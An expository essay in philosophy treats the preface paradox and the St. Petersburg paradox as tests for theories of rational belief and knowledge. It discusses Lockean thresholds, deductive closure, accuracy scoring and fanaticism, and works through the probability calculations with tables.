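# The Preface and St. Petersburg Paradoxes as Tests for Theories of Rational Belief and Knowledge

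## The two paradoxes and what a theory must do to pass

The preface paradox and the St. Petersburg paradox are puzzles about small chances of being wrong. The preface paradox comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. An author has good reason to believe every claim in her book, but experience also gives her good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true. The St. Petersburg paradox comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A simple coin game has an infinite expected value, so the standard theory implies that it is worth any price, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. The two puzzles have largely separate literatures, but together they are a demanding test for any theory of what a rational person may believe, know and do.

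### Belief, credence and questions

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of confidence in it, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone about to roll a die might have a credence of 5/6 that it will not land on six. Belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a claim to be true. Most people who have heard of the Battle of Hastings believe it took place in 1066, but would have to think before putting a number on their confidence.

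Philosophers disagree about how the two attitudes fit together. On the threshold, or Lockean, view, to believe a claim rationally is just to have a high enough credence in it, say 0.99. Other theories make high probability necessary for belief but not sufficient, and some do not require it at all.

Closure is the principle that someone who rationally believes several claims may also believe what follows from them together. For example, a traveller who rationally believes that the train leaves at 10:00 and that the walk to the station takes half an hour may also believe that anyone who sets out on foot at 9:45 will miss it. Closure also has a version for knowledge.

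A question, in the technical sense, is a set of mutually exclusive answers that together cover every possibility. "How many errors does this book of 100 claims contain?" has 101 answers, from none to 100. "Exactly which claims are false?" is a finer question about the same book, with 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The difference matters because several recent theories make belief depend on a question. For instance, Goodman and Salow (2021) hold in *Knowledge from Probability* that what a person counts as knowing or believing depends on which question the context supplies.

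### Makinson's author

Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) starts from a habit of academic writers, who thank their colleagues and then take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some also admit that errors do remain, as the mathematician R. L. Wilder did in the preface to a 1952 textbook. Makinson thought that taking responsibility is usually a social ritual, but that the admission is often sincere.

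Suppose the book makes n claims, s₁ to sₙ, and the author believes each of them. Readers and reviewers sent in corrections to the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, with good reason, that this book has a mistake somewhere, which means that s₁ to sₙ are not all true. The author now has n + 1 beliefs, one for each claim and one for the preface. These beliefs are jointly inconsistent, meaning that they cannot all be true. If any one were removed, the rest could be true together, which is perhaps why nothing looks wrong when the author goes through them one at a time.

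The author in Makinson's example knowingly holds logically incompatible beliefs, and seems sensible for doing so. Philosophers had commonly dismissed as absurd the idea that a rational person could hold such beliefs.

Makinson used no numbers. The author's modesty comes from a track record, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that the puzzle does not depend on any rule that turns high probability into belief. But numbers make the conflict easier to examine. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.99 and the claims are independent, so the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another. The chance that all n claims are true is then 0.99ⁿ.

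| Claims in the book | Chance that all are true | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 | 10 |

With 69 claims, the book is more likely than not to contain an error. The table has a row for 459 claims because that is the shortest book for which "there is an error somewhere" has a probability of at least 0.99, making it as probable as any claim in the text. At that length or longer, a person who believes whatever reaches 0.99 will believe every claim and the preface as well. Better research only increases the length at which the problem arises. If each claim has a probability of 0.9999, a book of 10,000 claims again has only a 0.37 probability of containing no errors.

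Treating the claims as independent is a simplification. If all 100 claims rested on one archive that was either wholly sound or wholly forged, they would be all true or all false, and the chance that all are true would be 0.99. If the evidence guaranteed that exactly one of the 100 was false, that chance would be zero. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, as it is when the claims are independent. So the probabilities of the individual claims do not determine how likely the whole book is to be right, and a theory of belief based only on claims taken one by one will leave out something the author can see.

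Makinson tentatively proposed distinguishing the rationality of each belief in a collection from the rationality of the collection as a whole. On his account, the case shows only that each of the n + 1 beliefs is rational, which is surprising but not paradoxical. The paradox arises when someone takes this to prove that the whole set is rational. He added a perhaps unwelcome consequence, that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change the ones he has.

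The track record supports the preface, and each claim has its own evidence, so it is hard to see which belief the author should give up. The author also has no more reason to reject one claim than another. Makinson's distinction describes the predicament accurately enough, but it doesn't settle what the author should believe.

### How a book differs from a lottery

Four years earlier the philosopher Henry Kyburg had described a similar conflict, now called the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and a probability of 0.99 is enough for rational belief. Ticket 1 has a 0.99 chance of losing, so a person may believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. By closure the person may then believe that every ticket will lose. But the person also rationally believes that one ticket will win. Kyburg responded by giving up the step that combines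 the separate beliefs into one, and many philosophers took the preface case as support for that choice.

The lottery and preface cases have the same structure, and some theories treat them alike, but people judge them differently. Many deny that anyone can know, before the draw, that a given ticket will lose, but few would say the same of a well-researched historical claim. In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong (2023) makes this contrast central to a version of the preface paradox about knowledge, in which an author learns that exactly one claim in the book is false.

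Probability alone does not explain the contrast. In a lottery with a million tickets, "this ticket will lose" is more probable than nearly any claim in a history book, yet people hesitate to assert it. Once they hear a newscaster announce a different winning number, they readily assert that the ticket lost, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even though newscasters sometimes misread numbers. Hong mentions two common explanations for the hesitation, that the evidence is perfectly symmetrical between the tickets and that it is purely statistical. Neither fits the book, because its author may have based some claims on observation, some on reading and some on inference.

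The lottery and the preface also differ in how their claims bear on each other. The philosopher John Pollock pointed this out in an argument that *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 2013) sets out and criticises. In the 100-ticket lottery, learning that other tickets have lost lowers the probability that mine will lose. After 98 have lost, the chance that a remaining ticket wins has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. When a fact-checker confirms some of a book's claims, however, the rest tend to become, if anything, more credible, because the author has turned out to be careful.

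Pollock needed a difference between the lottery and the preface. His rule for the lottery was that when someone has equally good reasons for each of a set of jointly inconsistent claims, none of them is justified. Applied to the preface, that rule would make every claim in the book unjustified for its author. Pollock therefore limited the rule to cases like the lottery and concluded that the author may believe all the claims in the book and should give up the preface's claim that some of them are false.

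Doerpmund objects that Pollock draws the line between the book and the lottery in the wrong place. In a lottery of a million tickets, one draw in a hundred might have no winner. Each losing ticket would still make every other ticket likelier to win. But as more tickets lose, it also becomes more probable that the draw has no winner, and by Pollock's own reasoning one could conclude that all the tickets lose. The contrast between book and lottery still describes typical cases, but it looks too weak to serve as a rule for deciding when someone may believe a long list of probable claims. A theory that handles the lottery by forbidding belief about the tickets still needs a separate account of the book.

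### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so one flip pays 2 dollars, two flips pay 4, and the prize keeps doubling without limit. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed an early version with a die in a 1713 letter, and Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The name comes from the journal of the academy in St. Petersburg, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published a paper on the problem in 1738.

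On the usual view, a fair price for one game is its expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 dollars. Over many such tickets the average winnings settle near 5 dollars, which is one reason to treat that figure as the ticket's worth.

For the St. Petersburg game, the first heads comes on flip n only if the coin lands tails n − 1 times and then heads, and the probability of that is (½)ⁿ. The prize is 2ⁿ. Each possible outcome therefore contributes (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar, and the outcomes never run out:

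½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

If the house caps the game at N flips and pays nothing when no heads has come up, the expected value is exactly N dollars. Each additional flip allowed adds one dollar, because its prize is twice as large and half as likely as the one before. For an expected value of 100 dollars, the house must be willing to flip up to 100 times and pay out as much as 2¹⁰⁰ dollars, a number with 31 digits.

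Yet the player will almost certainly win very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the chance of winning no more than 2 dollars as one half, and of winning no more than 4 as three quarters. A player who pays 100 dollars makes a profit only if the first six flips all land tails, which happens one time in 64. A player who follows expected value should still pay the 100 dollars, or even a million. This is a paradox only in a loose sense, because there is no contradiction, but almost nobody can accept this conclusion from a principle that almost everybody uses. Restating the prizes in units of whatever the player values, instead of money, blocks the oldest reply, that a second million is worth less to its owner than the first.

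People typically offer only a few dollars to play the game. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, auctioned it for real money to 20 students, whose median bid was 1.75 dollars. Another 220 bids, all hypothetical, had a median of 1.50 dollars, although one was 50,000 dollars. The prizes in their game started at 1 dollar, not 2 as in the game described here. Bids rose in proportion to the starting prize, so the medians correspond to about 3.50 and 3 dollars for our version.

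The real-money group was small, and giving each student only 5 or 10 dollars to play with may have held bids down. But the hypothetical bids had no such limit and were no higher. The capped games are more telling. When Hayden and Platt raised the limit from 3 flips to 15, the expected value rose from 2.50 to 8.50 dollars, but the typical bid hardly changed. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, found much the same with euros. Once the top prize passed 16 euros, raising it further no longer changed what people offered. People seem to ignore long runs altogether, though experiments of this kind cannot show that they are right to do so.

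### Why one theory should handle both

In both paradoxes, a person must decide when to treat a small chance of error as no chance at all. Nicolaus's uncle James Bernoulli called a thing "morally certain" when its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. He wanted magistrates to fix the level for the courts, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000. His book appeared with a foreword by Nicolaus in 1713, the year of Nicolaus's letter about the game. According to Neugebauer, Nicolaus then applied the same idea to the game, suggesting that a run of more than five tosses was already "morally impossible".

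If we use James Bernoulli's lower figure, we ignore any chance of error of 0.01 or less. The book's author can then ignore the possibility of error in each claim, and the coin player can ignore the possibility that heads takes more than seven flips, because the chance of seven tails in a row is 1 in 128, or about 0.008. Only the first seven terms of the infinite sum remain.

Ignoring small chances causes a different problem in each paradox. In the preface paradox, the small chances of error in a hundred claims add up, so the author has more likely than not overlooked a mistake. In the St. Petersburg game, the ignored chances stay small even in total, but the prizes attached to them grow as fast as the chances shrink. Refusing to ignore any chance is no better, because the author then believes none of the claims and the player should be willing to pay any price to play.

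A repair for one case can also have odd effects in the other. Raising the level from 0.99 to 0.9999 protects a longer book, but it also obliges the player to take seriously runs of up to 14 flips, the longest of which pays 16,384 dollars. If the level can vary between the two cases, a theory has to explain what sets it. Testing a single theory on both cases is therefore more informative than solving each puzzle separately. Hong did this in work that Goodman and Salow describe as very close to their own. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* focuses on choice, asking whether someone weighing up the game should consider an event as improbable as a first heads on the 100th flip at all.

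### Six requirements

Six requirements will serve as the test.

1. Closure: whoever rationally believes (or knows) some claims may also believe (or know) what follows from them together.
2. Minimum probability: nobody rationally believes a claim unless its probability on the evidence reaches a set level.
3. Modesty: a careful author may rationally believe that the book contains at least one error.
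4. No scepticism about ordinary beliefs: people rationally believe, and know, a great many things of which they are not certain.
5. Sensible change on new evidence: a discovery should not cost people beliefs that it gives them no reason to doubt. In particular, finding out that something they already believed is true should not make them give up anything else.
6. Sensible choices: a person's beliefs, or knowledge, should not lead to paying any price for a minute chance of a vast prize, nor to disregarding small chances of serious harm.

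No theory can meet all six at full strength. If the author rationally believes every claim in the book, closure allows the author to believe that all of them are true, while modesty allows the belief that at least one is false. Closure then also allows the author to believe the conjunction of the two, which is a contradiction. Theories differ in what they weaken and by how much.

The main support for closure is that people extend their knowledge by deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle*, most people think they can always add to their knowledge by accepting what follows from it. Another argument, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns how people respond to paradoxes. A paradox is commonly a short list of plausible claims that cannot all be true, and it moves people to give one of them up. They would have no reason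 to do so if holding jointly inconsistent beliefs were perfectly rational. A defender of Kyburg can answer that inconsistency is tolerable across hundreds of beliefs but not among four. That answer has some force, though it leaves open where the tolerance should stop.

Some philosophers reject closure even for inferences from a single claim, because of their views about what knowledge is. The preface paradox gives no reason to do this. Whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself, so an inference from a single premise adds no risk. Risk builds up only when someone combines many premises. A theory that rejects closure only for large sets of premises gives up less than one that rejects it altogether.

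Without a minimum probability, a person could rationally believe things that are almost certainly false. For example, the probability that a book of 1,000 independent claims contains no errors is 0.00004, lower than the probability of fourteen heads in a row. Scientific practice also supports a minimum. In the twentieth century, journal editors began to require that a hypothesis pass statistical tests before they would accept it, and they wanted stricter tests where a false hypothesis would do more damage. The requirement that every belief meet a minimum probability is weaker than the threshold view, which also counts whatever meets the minimum as a belief.

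Minimum probability and closure are sometimes compatible. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) characterises the probability assignments under which high-probability beliefs are closed under deduction for a suitable threshold. For example, suppose one complete description of the situation has a probability of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9. Any claim that reaches 0.9 must be true on that description, since otherwise its probability could be at most 0.05. All the believed claims are therefore true on that description, and so is everything that follows from them, which means those consequences also have a probability of at least 0.95. In the book of 100 independent claims, by contrast, even the most likely description, on which every claim is true, has a probability of only 0.37. Goodman and Salow trace the general difficulty to the fact that people have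 probable beliefs on many independent subjects, and the conjunction of all these beliefs is liable to be improbable.

The author's track record supports the modest belief that the book contains at least one error, and for a long book so does the arithmetic. At 100 claims the chance of an error is only 0.63, so a theory that requires a probability of at least 0.99 for belief can reasonably rule out the modest belief. The book of 1,000 claims is therefore the fairer test. Keith Lehrer, as Doerpmund reports, has argued against the modest belief on the grounds that an inquirer may aim to accept all truths and reject all falsehoods, and anyone who accepts that at least one of their beliefs is false is sure to miss that aim. For the longer book, though, the chance of getting everything right was only 0.00004 to begin with, so giving it up seems a small loss compared with the near-certainty of being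 right about the error.

The case against scepticism rests on examples. The author in Hong's paper believes that there is a dog in the backyard because she can see it, and that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 because others have told her. Neither belief is beyond all doubt, but a theory that rules out both does not match what people mean by "believe" and "know". A sceptic can use the lottery to argue that nobody knows any ordinary claim. For any such claim, some lottery ticket is more likely to lose than the claim is to be true. Nobody knows that the ticket will lose, and what is known cannot be less probable than what is not known. This last premise is doubtful, because people take themselves to know the winning number from the news even when the newscaster is more likely to misspeak than their own ticket is to win.

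If a referee checks the first chapter and finds it correct, it would be strange for the author to respond by abandoning a belief stated in the second. The best-known theory of how beliefs should change, AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, requires much more. Under AGM, a person who discovers something compatible with all their beliefs should add it, draw the consequences and keep every earlier belief. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, argue that this is too strict, partly because of what someone should think while watching a coin land tails again and again. The fifth requirement is deliberately milder, so that a theory does not fail merely for departing from AGM.

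To meet the last requirement, a theory must avoid fanaticism without ignoring all small chances. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain modest good, and a player who would hand over a life's savings for one St. Petersburg game is a fanatic in this sense. But small chances often deserve attention. When the mathematician d'Alembert proposed to treat probabilities below 1 in 10,000 as zero, Edward Gibbon replied by imagining a lottery that would choose one of 10,000 ticket holders for immediate death, and wondered whether any of them would feel at ease.

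The preface writer is in a similar position. Suppose a reader offers to pay the writer 10 dollars if a certain claim in the book is true, and the writer must pay 10,000 dollars if it is false. If the claim has a probability of 0.99, the writer's expected result is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, a loss of about 90 dollars. The writer can decline the bet and still believe the claim. But the writer should accept the bet under a theory that lets people treat any claim they believe as certain in every decision.

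## Testing belief as high probability on the preface case

The threshold view easily explains why the writer turns down the reader's bet. If t, the minimum credence for belief, is 0.99, the writer believes the claim but can still use the credence to decide whether to bet, and so declines. The book as a whole is a harder case for the view.

Richard Foley called this view the Lockean thesis, after remarks on degrees of assent in John Locke's *Essay*. Some defenders think that belief is simply high credence. Others think that belief and credence are separate states of mind, which a rational person keeps consistent. The difference hardly matters for the preface case, because in both versions a rational author believes exactly those claims whose probability reaches the threshold t.

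### Why a higher threshold does not help

If each of the book's 1,000 independent claims has a probability of 0.99, and the threshold t is also 0.99, then every claim reaches the threshold. The claim that the book contains an error also reaches it, but the conjunction of all 1,000 claims has a probability of only about 0.00004. Closure therefore fails, because the author believes each claim but is not permitted to believe their conjunction.

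The same thing happens at any threshold t below 1. Suppose a book has n independent claims, each with a probability of exactly t. The probability that all of them are true is tⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the book gets longer. Once tⁿ is no greater than 1 − t, the probability that the book contains an error reaches the threshold too.

| Threshold | Shortest book if the claims are independent | Shortest book if no two claims can be false together |
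|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 claims | 9 claims |
| 0.99 | 459 claims | 99 claims |
| 0.999 | 6,905 claims | 999 claims |
| 0.9999 | 92,099 claims | 9,999 claims |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the errors exclude one another. Their probabilities then add up, so the probability of at least one error reaches the threshold for belief as early as possible. Only a threshold of exactly 1 avoids the problem, but an author who used it would believe none of the book's claims, because none of them is certain.

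The threshold view also treats Kyburg's lottery like the book, implying that a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. Many philosophers reject the view for this reason alone. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, answers that ordinary speech supports the view. People happily say "I think her ticket will lose" before a draw, or "I think it will rain" on hearing that the chance is 70 percent. It sounds odd to say that the dog is probably outside but that one doesn't think she is. Dorst takes thinking and believing to be the same state, because it sounds just as odd to say that someone has one without the other.

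This is decent evidence about the English word "think", but weaker evidence about the attitude that interested Makinson, which an author expresses by printing a claim in a book without qualification. An author who thought a treaty dated from 1340, but was only 70 percent confident, would normally qualify the claim.

### The case for giving up closure

Kyburg rejected the step from separate beliefs to belief in their conjunction, and joked that philosophers who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén uses "deductive cogency" for the demand that beliefs be consistent and closed, and reports that the paradox has led a number of philosophers to give this demand at most a very limited role.

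Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives a version of the preface case in which a scholar is modest about her book because every earlier book on her subject contained mistakes. If she combines her beliefs by closure, she must believe that hers is the first book in the field without an error. Her only evidence for that is her careful research, and her predecessors did careful research too.

She could avoid the conclusion by believing less, but it is hard to see where she should stop. To be sure of having no false beliefs about her subject, she would have to give up nearly all her beliefs about it, most of which are true. Foley replied that it can be rational to hold beliefs while knowing that at least one is false, when every way of avoiding this would require giving up too much.

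David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) is a book-length defence of this position. Christensen argues that logic constrains rational credence through the laws of probability. Under those laws, a claim cannot be more probable than something that follows from it, and every contradiction has a probability of zero. On this view, all-or-nothing beliefs need no separate logical rules, so an author whose credences obey the laws of probability can believe every claim and the preface without making any mistake in reasoning.

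### What a deductive argument is for

If closure fails, a person can believe all the premises of an argument and see that the conclusion follows, yet have no obligation to believe the conclusion. Mathematicians, lawyers and historians do not seem to reason that way. Hong repeats a joke of Saul Kripke's, who would exclaim "Oh no, I've just committed the fallacy of logical deduction!" after finishing a faultless deduction.

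Defenders of the threshold view have a good reply, which starts from a simple fact about probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. So the improbability of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

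1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + (1 − P(A₂)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))

Here C is the conclusion and A₁ to Aₙ are the premises. Suppose a historian argues that a certain bishop did not write a certain letter. The premises are that the letter dates from 1340 or later, that the register recording a bishop's death in 1338 is genuine, and that the register refers to this bishop and not to a namesake. If each premise has a probability of 0.99, each has a 0.01 chance of being false. The conclusion then has at most a 0.03 chance of being false, so its probability is at least 0.97.

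Easwaran traces how the guaranteed minimum probability of a conjunction falls as claims are added. If two claims each have probability 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.98. With three claims the minimum is 0.97, but with 100 the conjunction can have any probability up to 0.99. For the 1,000-claim book, the improbabilities add up to 10, but this upper bound is uninformative because no improbability can be greater than 1. This arithmetic explains why the historian is right both to trust the argument about the bishop and to doubt that the whole book is true.

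The bound also lets us reason from an improbable conclusion back to its premises. Suppose four premises entail a conclusion that has a probability of only 0.05. The premises' chances of error must then add up to at least 0.95, so at least one premise has nearly a one in four chance of being false. This is why a short argument for an incredible conclusion gives people a reason to give up a premise. The bound also limits how much inconsistency Kyburg's defenders should tolerate. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one must be false, so their chances of error must add up to at least 1. At a threshold of 0.99 that takes at least 100 beliefs, so the preface writer's thousand and one beliefs can all be rational, but four jointly inconsistent beliefs cannot.

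Even with this reply, the historian may believe all three premises and accept that the argument is valid, yet not believe the conclusion about the bishop. This happens if the conclusion has a probability of only 0.97, below the threshold of 0.99. It can happen with just two premises. Nothing has gone badly wrong, because the historian is still 97 percent confident in the conclusion, but a colleague who heard only what the historian believes would be baffled.

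The problem gets worse when the historian uses the conclusion as a premise in another argument. To judge whether the next conclusion is probable enough to believe, the historian needs to remember how much probability has already been lost, and a list of beliefs does not contain this information. So the threshold view can explain what deductive arguments are for, but only by giving credence the role that people usually give to belief.

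Some have tried to recover part of the conjunction rule. Makinson returned to his own puzzle nearly half a century later in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012). He accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, looks for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep an inconsistent set, and partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule. In *When adjunction fails*, Teng looks for restricted forms of the rule that suit claims whose chance of error is below a set limit. Such rules seem natural for anyone who accepts the bound, since it shows how much probability can be lost at each step.

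Dorst offers being sure as an alternative for people who want a fully closed attitude. If several claims each have a probability of 1, so does everything that follows from them together. But a modest author is not sure of the claims in the book. Dorst adds that what counts as being sure varies with context, so an author might count as sure of one claim while discussing it, but there is still no context in which the author is sure of all 1,000.

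### Losing beliefs by being proved right

Besides closure, the threshold view fails the requirement that learning that one belief is true should not force a person to give up others. Suppose the author of a 100-claim book learns from a completely reliable source that exactly one claim is false, but not which one. Each claim has a probability of 0.99, so at a threshold of 0.99 the author believes all of them. A referee then checks the first claim and confirms it. The error must be among the remaining 99 claims, so the probability of each falls to 98/99, or about 0.9899. This is below the threshold, so the author must give up all 99 beliefs.

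A sensible theory should not allow this, and the fifth requirement rules it out. Goodman and Salow list several principles about how beliefs should respond to discoveries, and find that the threshold view guarantees only a very weak one. If the threshold is above about 0.62, someone who discovers that an existing belief is true will never go from believing another claim to believing its opposite. Under Goodman and Salow's own question-relative rule, discovering that a belief is true never makes a person give up any other belief.

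This book is unusual, since confirming one claim in a book usually leaves the others at least as probable as before. A defender can also point out that the author's credences fell only from 0.99 to 0.9899. That seems correct, but if losing 99 beliefs does not matter because the credences are nearly the same, it is hard to see what the beliefs added.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold has so far been arbitrary, and a critic can fairly ask why belief should begin at 0.99 and not at 0.98. One answer comes from a research programme called epistemic utility theory, which involves scoring beliefs by their accuracy and working out which ones a person should expect to score best. William James had already noted in the 1890s that a believer has two conflicting aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. They conflict because someone who cared only about believing truths would believe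 everything, while someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing.

Let a true belief earn R points and a false belief lose W points, and let having no belief on a matter score zero. If a claim has a probability of p, believing it has an expected score of

p × R − (1 − p) × W

The expected score from believing a claim is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than W/(R + W). A person who wants the best expected score should therefore believe every claim with a probability above that threshold and none with a probability below it. At the threshold, believing and not believing do equally well. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, because it follows from how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is.

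Suppose R is 1 and W is 9, so that one false belief cancels out nine true ones. The threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. The 1,000-claim book then gives these results:

| Belief | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one claim in the book | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The book contains at least one error | 0.99996 | 0.9996 |
| Every claim in the book is true | 0.00004 | −8.9996 |

The expected score for believing a single claim is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90. The author expects about 900 points from believing all the claims and almost one more from believing the preface, for a total of about 901. Adding the conjunction would lower that total by almost nine points. The best-scoring set of beliefs is therefore inconsistent, and the author can see this. These beliefs would score worse than having none only if the book contained more than 100 errors, and the author expects 10.

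Easwaran reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the scholar has credences. On his test, the scholar is doing something wrong if some other set of beliefs would score at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case. Inconsistent beliefs can pass this test. Suppose exactly one of three suspects committed a burglary, and let a true belief gain R = 2 points and a false one lose W = 3. A detective who believes of each suspect that he is innocent is right about two and wrong about one, and scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 whoever did it. Believing nothing about any of them would score 0. Naming a culprit would score higher if the detective chose correctly but lower if not, and no other set of beliefs is sure to do at least as well.

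Some logical rules pass Easwaran's test. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, believing both a claim and its denial loses points in every case. Closure also holds for inferences from a single premise. Someone might believe that a battle took place in 1066 but not believe that it took place in the eleventh century. Exchanging the first belief for the second would gain points if the battle took place in another year of that century, and would make no difference otherwise. Easwaran thus derives single-premise closure, which the preface case never threatened, from accuracy alone.

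He hopes to show that credences are only a convenient summary of a person's beliefs. He proves that a set of beliefs passes his test if some probability assignment gives every possibility a nonzero chance and the set contains everything the assignment puts above W/(R + W) and nothing it puts below. But with as few as four possibilities and suitable values of R and W, some sets of beliefs pass although no probability assignment fits them. So the test does not yet require anyone to hold the beliefs of a threshold view. Judging beliefs by their expected scores does require this, but it assumes that people have credences.

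Dorst uses nearly the same mathematics for the opposite purpose, to show that beliefs are nothing over and above credences. He also lets the values of truth and error vary with the claim and the context. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. Most people, if asked who will win, would say they think Steve will, although the probability is only 0.48. Dorst, who treats beliefs as best guesses, argues that the question makes a wrong answer less bad and so lowers the threshold for belief.

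If the threshold can fall to 0.48 or lower, the theory gives up the minimum probability requirement, because no set level remains that every rational belief has to reach. The author could even believe that the whole book is true, if the benefit of being right about it were more than 23,000 times the harm of being wrong. Dorst would say that no ordinary question changes the stakes that much. Still, in this version the conversation rather than the theory of belief itself keeps improbable beliefs out.

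Another worry is about R and W themselves. Nearly everyone in this literature assumes that W is larger. If R were larger, a person who believed both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails would gain more from the true belief than they lost from the false one. In *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, Steinberger (2018) agrees that such a person would be irrational, but denies that accuracy can explain why, because there is no measure of accuracy until someone has decided how much truths and errors count. Easwaran had argued that the assumption is only a matter of naming, because an attitude that gained more for truth than it lost for error would be a lack of disbelief. Steinberger rejects this argument.

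If an error loses 9 points, the author should believe all 1,000 claims in the book. If it loses 999, the threshold for belief rises to 0.999, each claim has an expected score of about −9, and the author should believe none of them. Believing that the book contains an error still has a positive expected score of about 0.96, so the author should believe the preface and nothing else in the book. James thought that the choice between such attitudes to error was partly a matter of temperament. If he was right, expected accuracy cannot by itself protect ordinary beliefs against scepticism.

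### Whether beliefs can be scored one by one

All these calculations add up the scores of separate beliefs. An opponent can object that this settles the question in advance, because it gives no weight to consistency, so it is unsurprising that the best set is inconsistent. Perhaps the value of a set of beliefs, like that of a theory or a map, depends partly on whether its parts fit together. Easwaran calls the worry about adding up scores "a deeper challenge" and says he has not systematically investigated the alternatives.

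The result changes if the author loses an extra point for holding an inconsistent set. Giving up any one of the 1,000 claims but keeping the preface makes the set consistent, since the dropped claim might be the false one. This lowers the expected score from 901 to 900.1, while the penalty would lower it to 900. But the author has no reason to drop one claim rather than another. The new set is also still not closed, because it entails that the dropped claim is false. Believing that would have an expected score of −8.9, since the claim is 99 percent likely to be true.

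Dorst argues that the threshold view survives even if the value of a belief depends on what else a person believes, so that scores do not simply add up. If the author forms beliefs one at a time, all the others are fixed when the author reaches the last claim. Believing that claim will improve the total score by some amount if it is true and reduce it by some amount if it is false, so the author should believe it if its probability is above some threshold. Any claim could come last, and the order in which people consider questions should not affect what it is rational for them to believe, any more than renumbering an exam should change the right answers. Dorst concludes that every claim must have a threshold that does not depend on the author's other beliefs.

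Someone who values consistency can resist this argument, because Dorst assumes that adding a true belief always improves the total. Suppose the author already believes all 1,000 claims and is considering the preface. If inconsistency carries a penalty of 2 points, adding the preface lowers the total even if the preface is true, because the author gains 1 point and loses 2. Easwaran's partial defence of adding up scores has the same weakness, since one of its conditions is that a true belief always increases the value of a set. Both arguments therefore work only against an opponent who cares about nothing but how many beliefs are true and how many are false.

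Dorst would reply that this opponent has changed the subject. Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher had earlier asked what a person should believe in order to gain truth and avoid error, and in their accounts the person's beliefs are closed. According to Dorst, that is only because they required closure from the start. This seems a fair description of the disagreement. Accuracy does not support closure across a long book, so a defender of closure needs another reason for it. One candidate is that closure would let the historian use conclusions as premises without keeping track of a probability for each.

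### When high-probability beliefs are closed after all

*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* gives the exact condition under which the threshold view and closure can both hold. Suppose every complete description of how things might be has some chance of being true. Then there is a threshold between ½ and 1 at which a person's beliefs are closed and go beyond what is certain if and only if some description is more probable than all the less probable descriptions combined, and there is at least one less probable description. The paper calls this a step.

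Its own example has four descriptions, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The first is a step because 0.6 is more than the 0.4 total of the other three, and the second is a step because 0.3 is more than the 0.1 total of the last two. With a threshold of 0.6, the person believes everything that is true on the first description. With a threshold of 0.9, the person believes everything that is true on both of the first two. Both sets of beliefs are closed, but closure fails with a threshold of 0.65. "The first or the third description is correct" and "the first or the fourth is correct" each have a probability of 0.65, so the person believes both. Together they imply that the first is correct, which the person doesn't believe because its probability is only 0.6. Closure therefore depends on matching the threshold to the probabilities, and a stricter threshold can make it fail.

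The paper also shows that closure becomes more demanding as a person leaves more possibilities open. If someone's beliefs are closed and compatible with n complete descriptions, the conjunction of those beliefs must have a probability above n/(n + 1). This bound is 10/11, or about 0.91, for ten descriptions and about 0.999 for a thousand.

If a short book's author has a low enough threshold for belief, the author can believe every claim in it and also their conjunction. For ten independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.904. An author with a threshold of 0.9 can therefore believe each claim and the whole book. With a threshold of 0.99, the same author believes each claim but not the conjunction. Closure holds in the first case because the threshold is low enough for the whole book to meet it. Such a threshold exists for books of up to 68 such claims,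 the longest that are more likely than not to be free of error.

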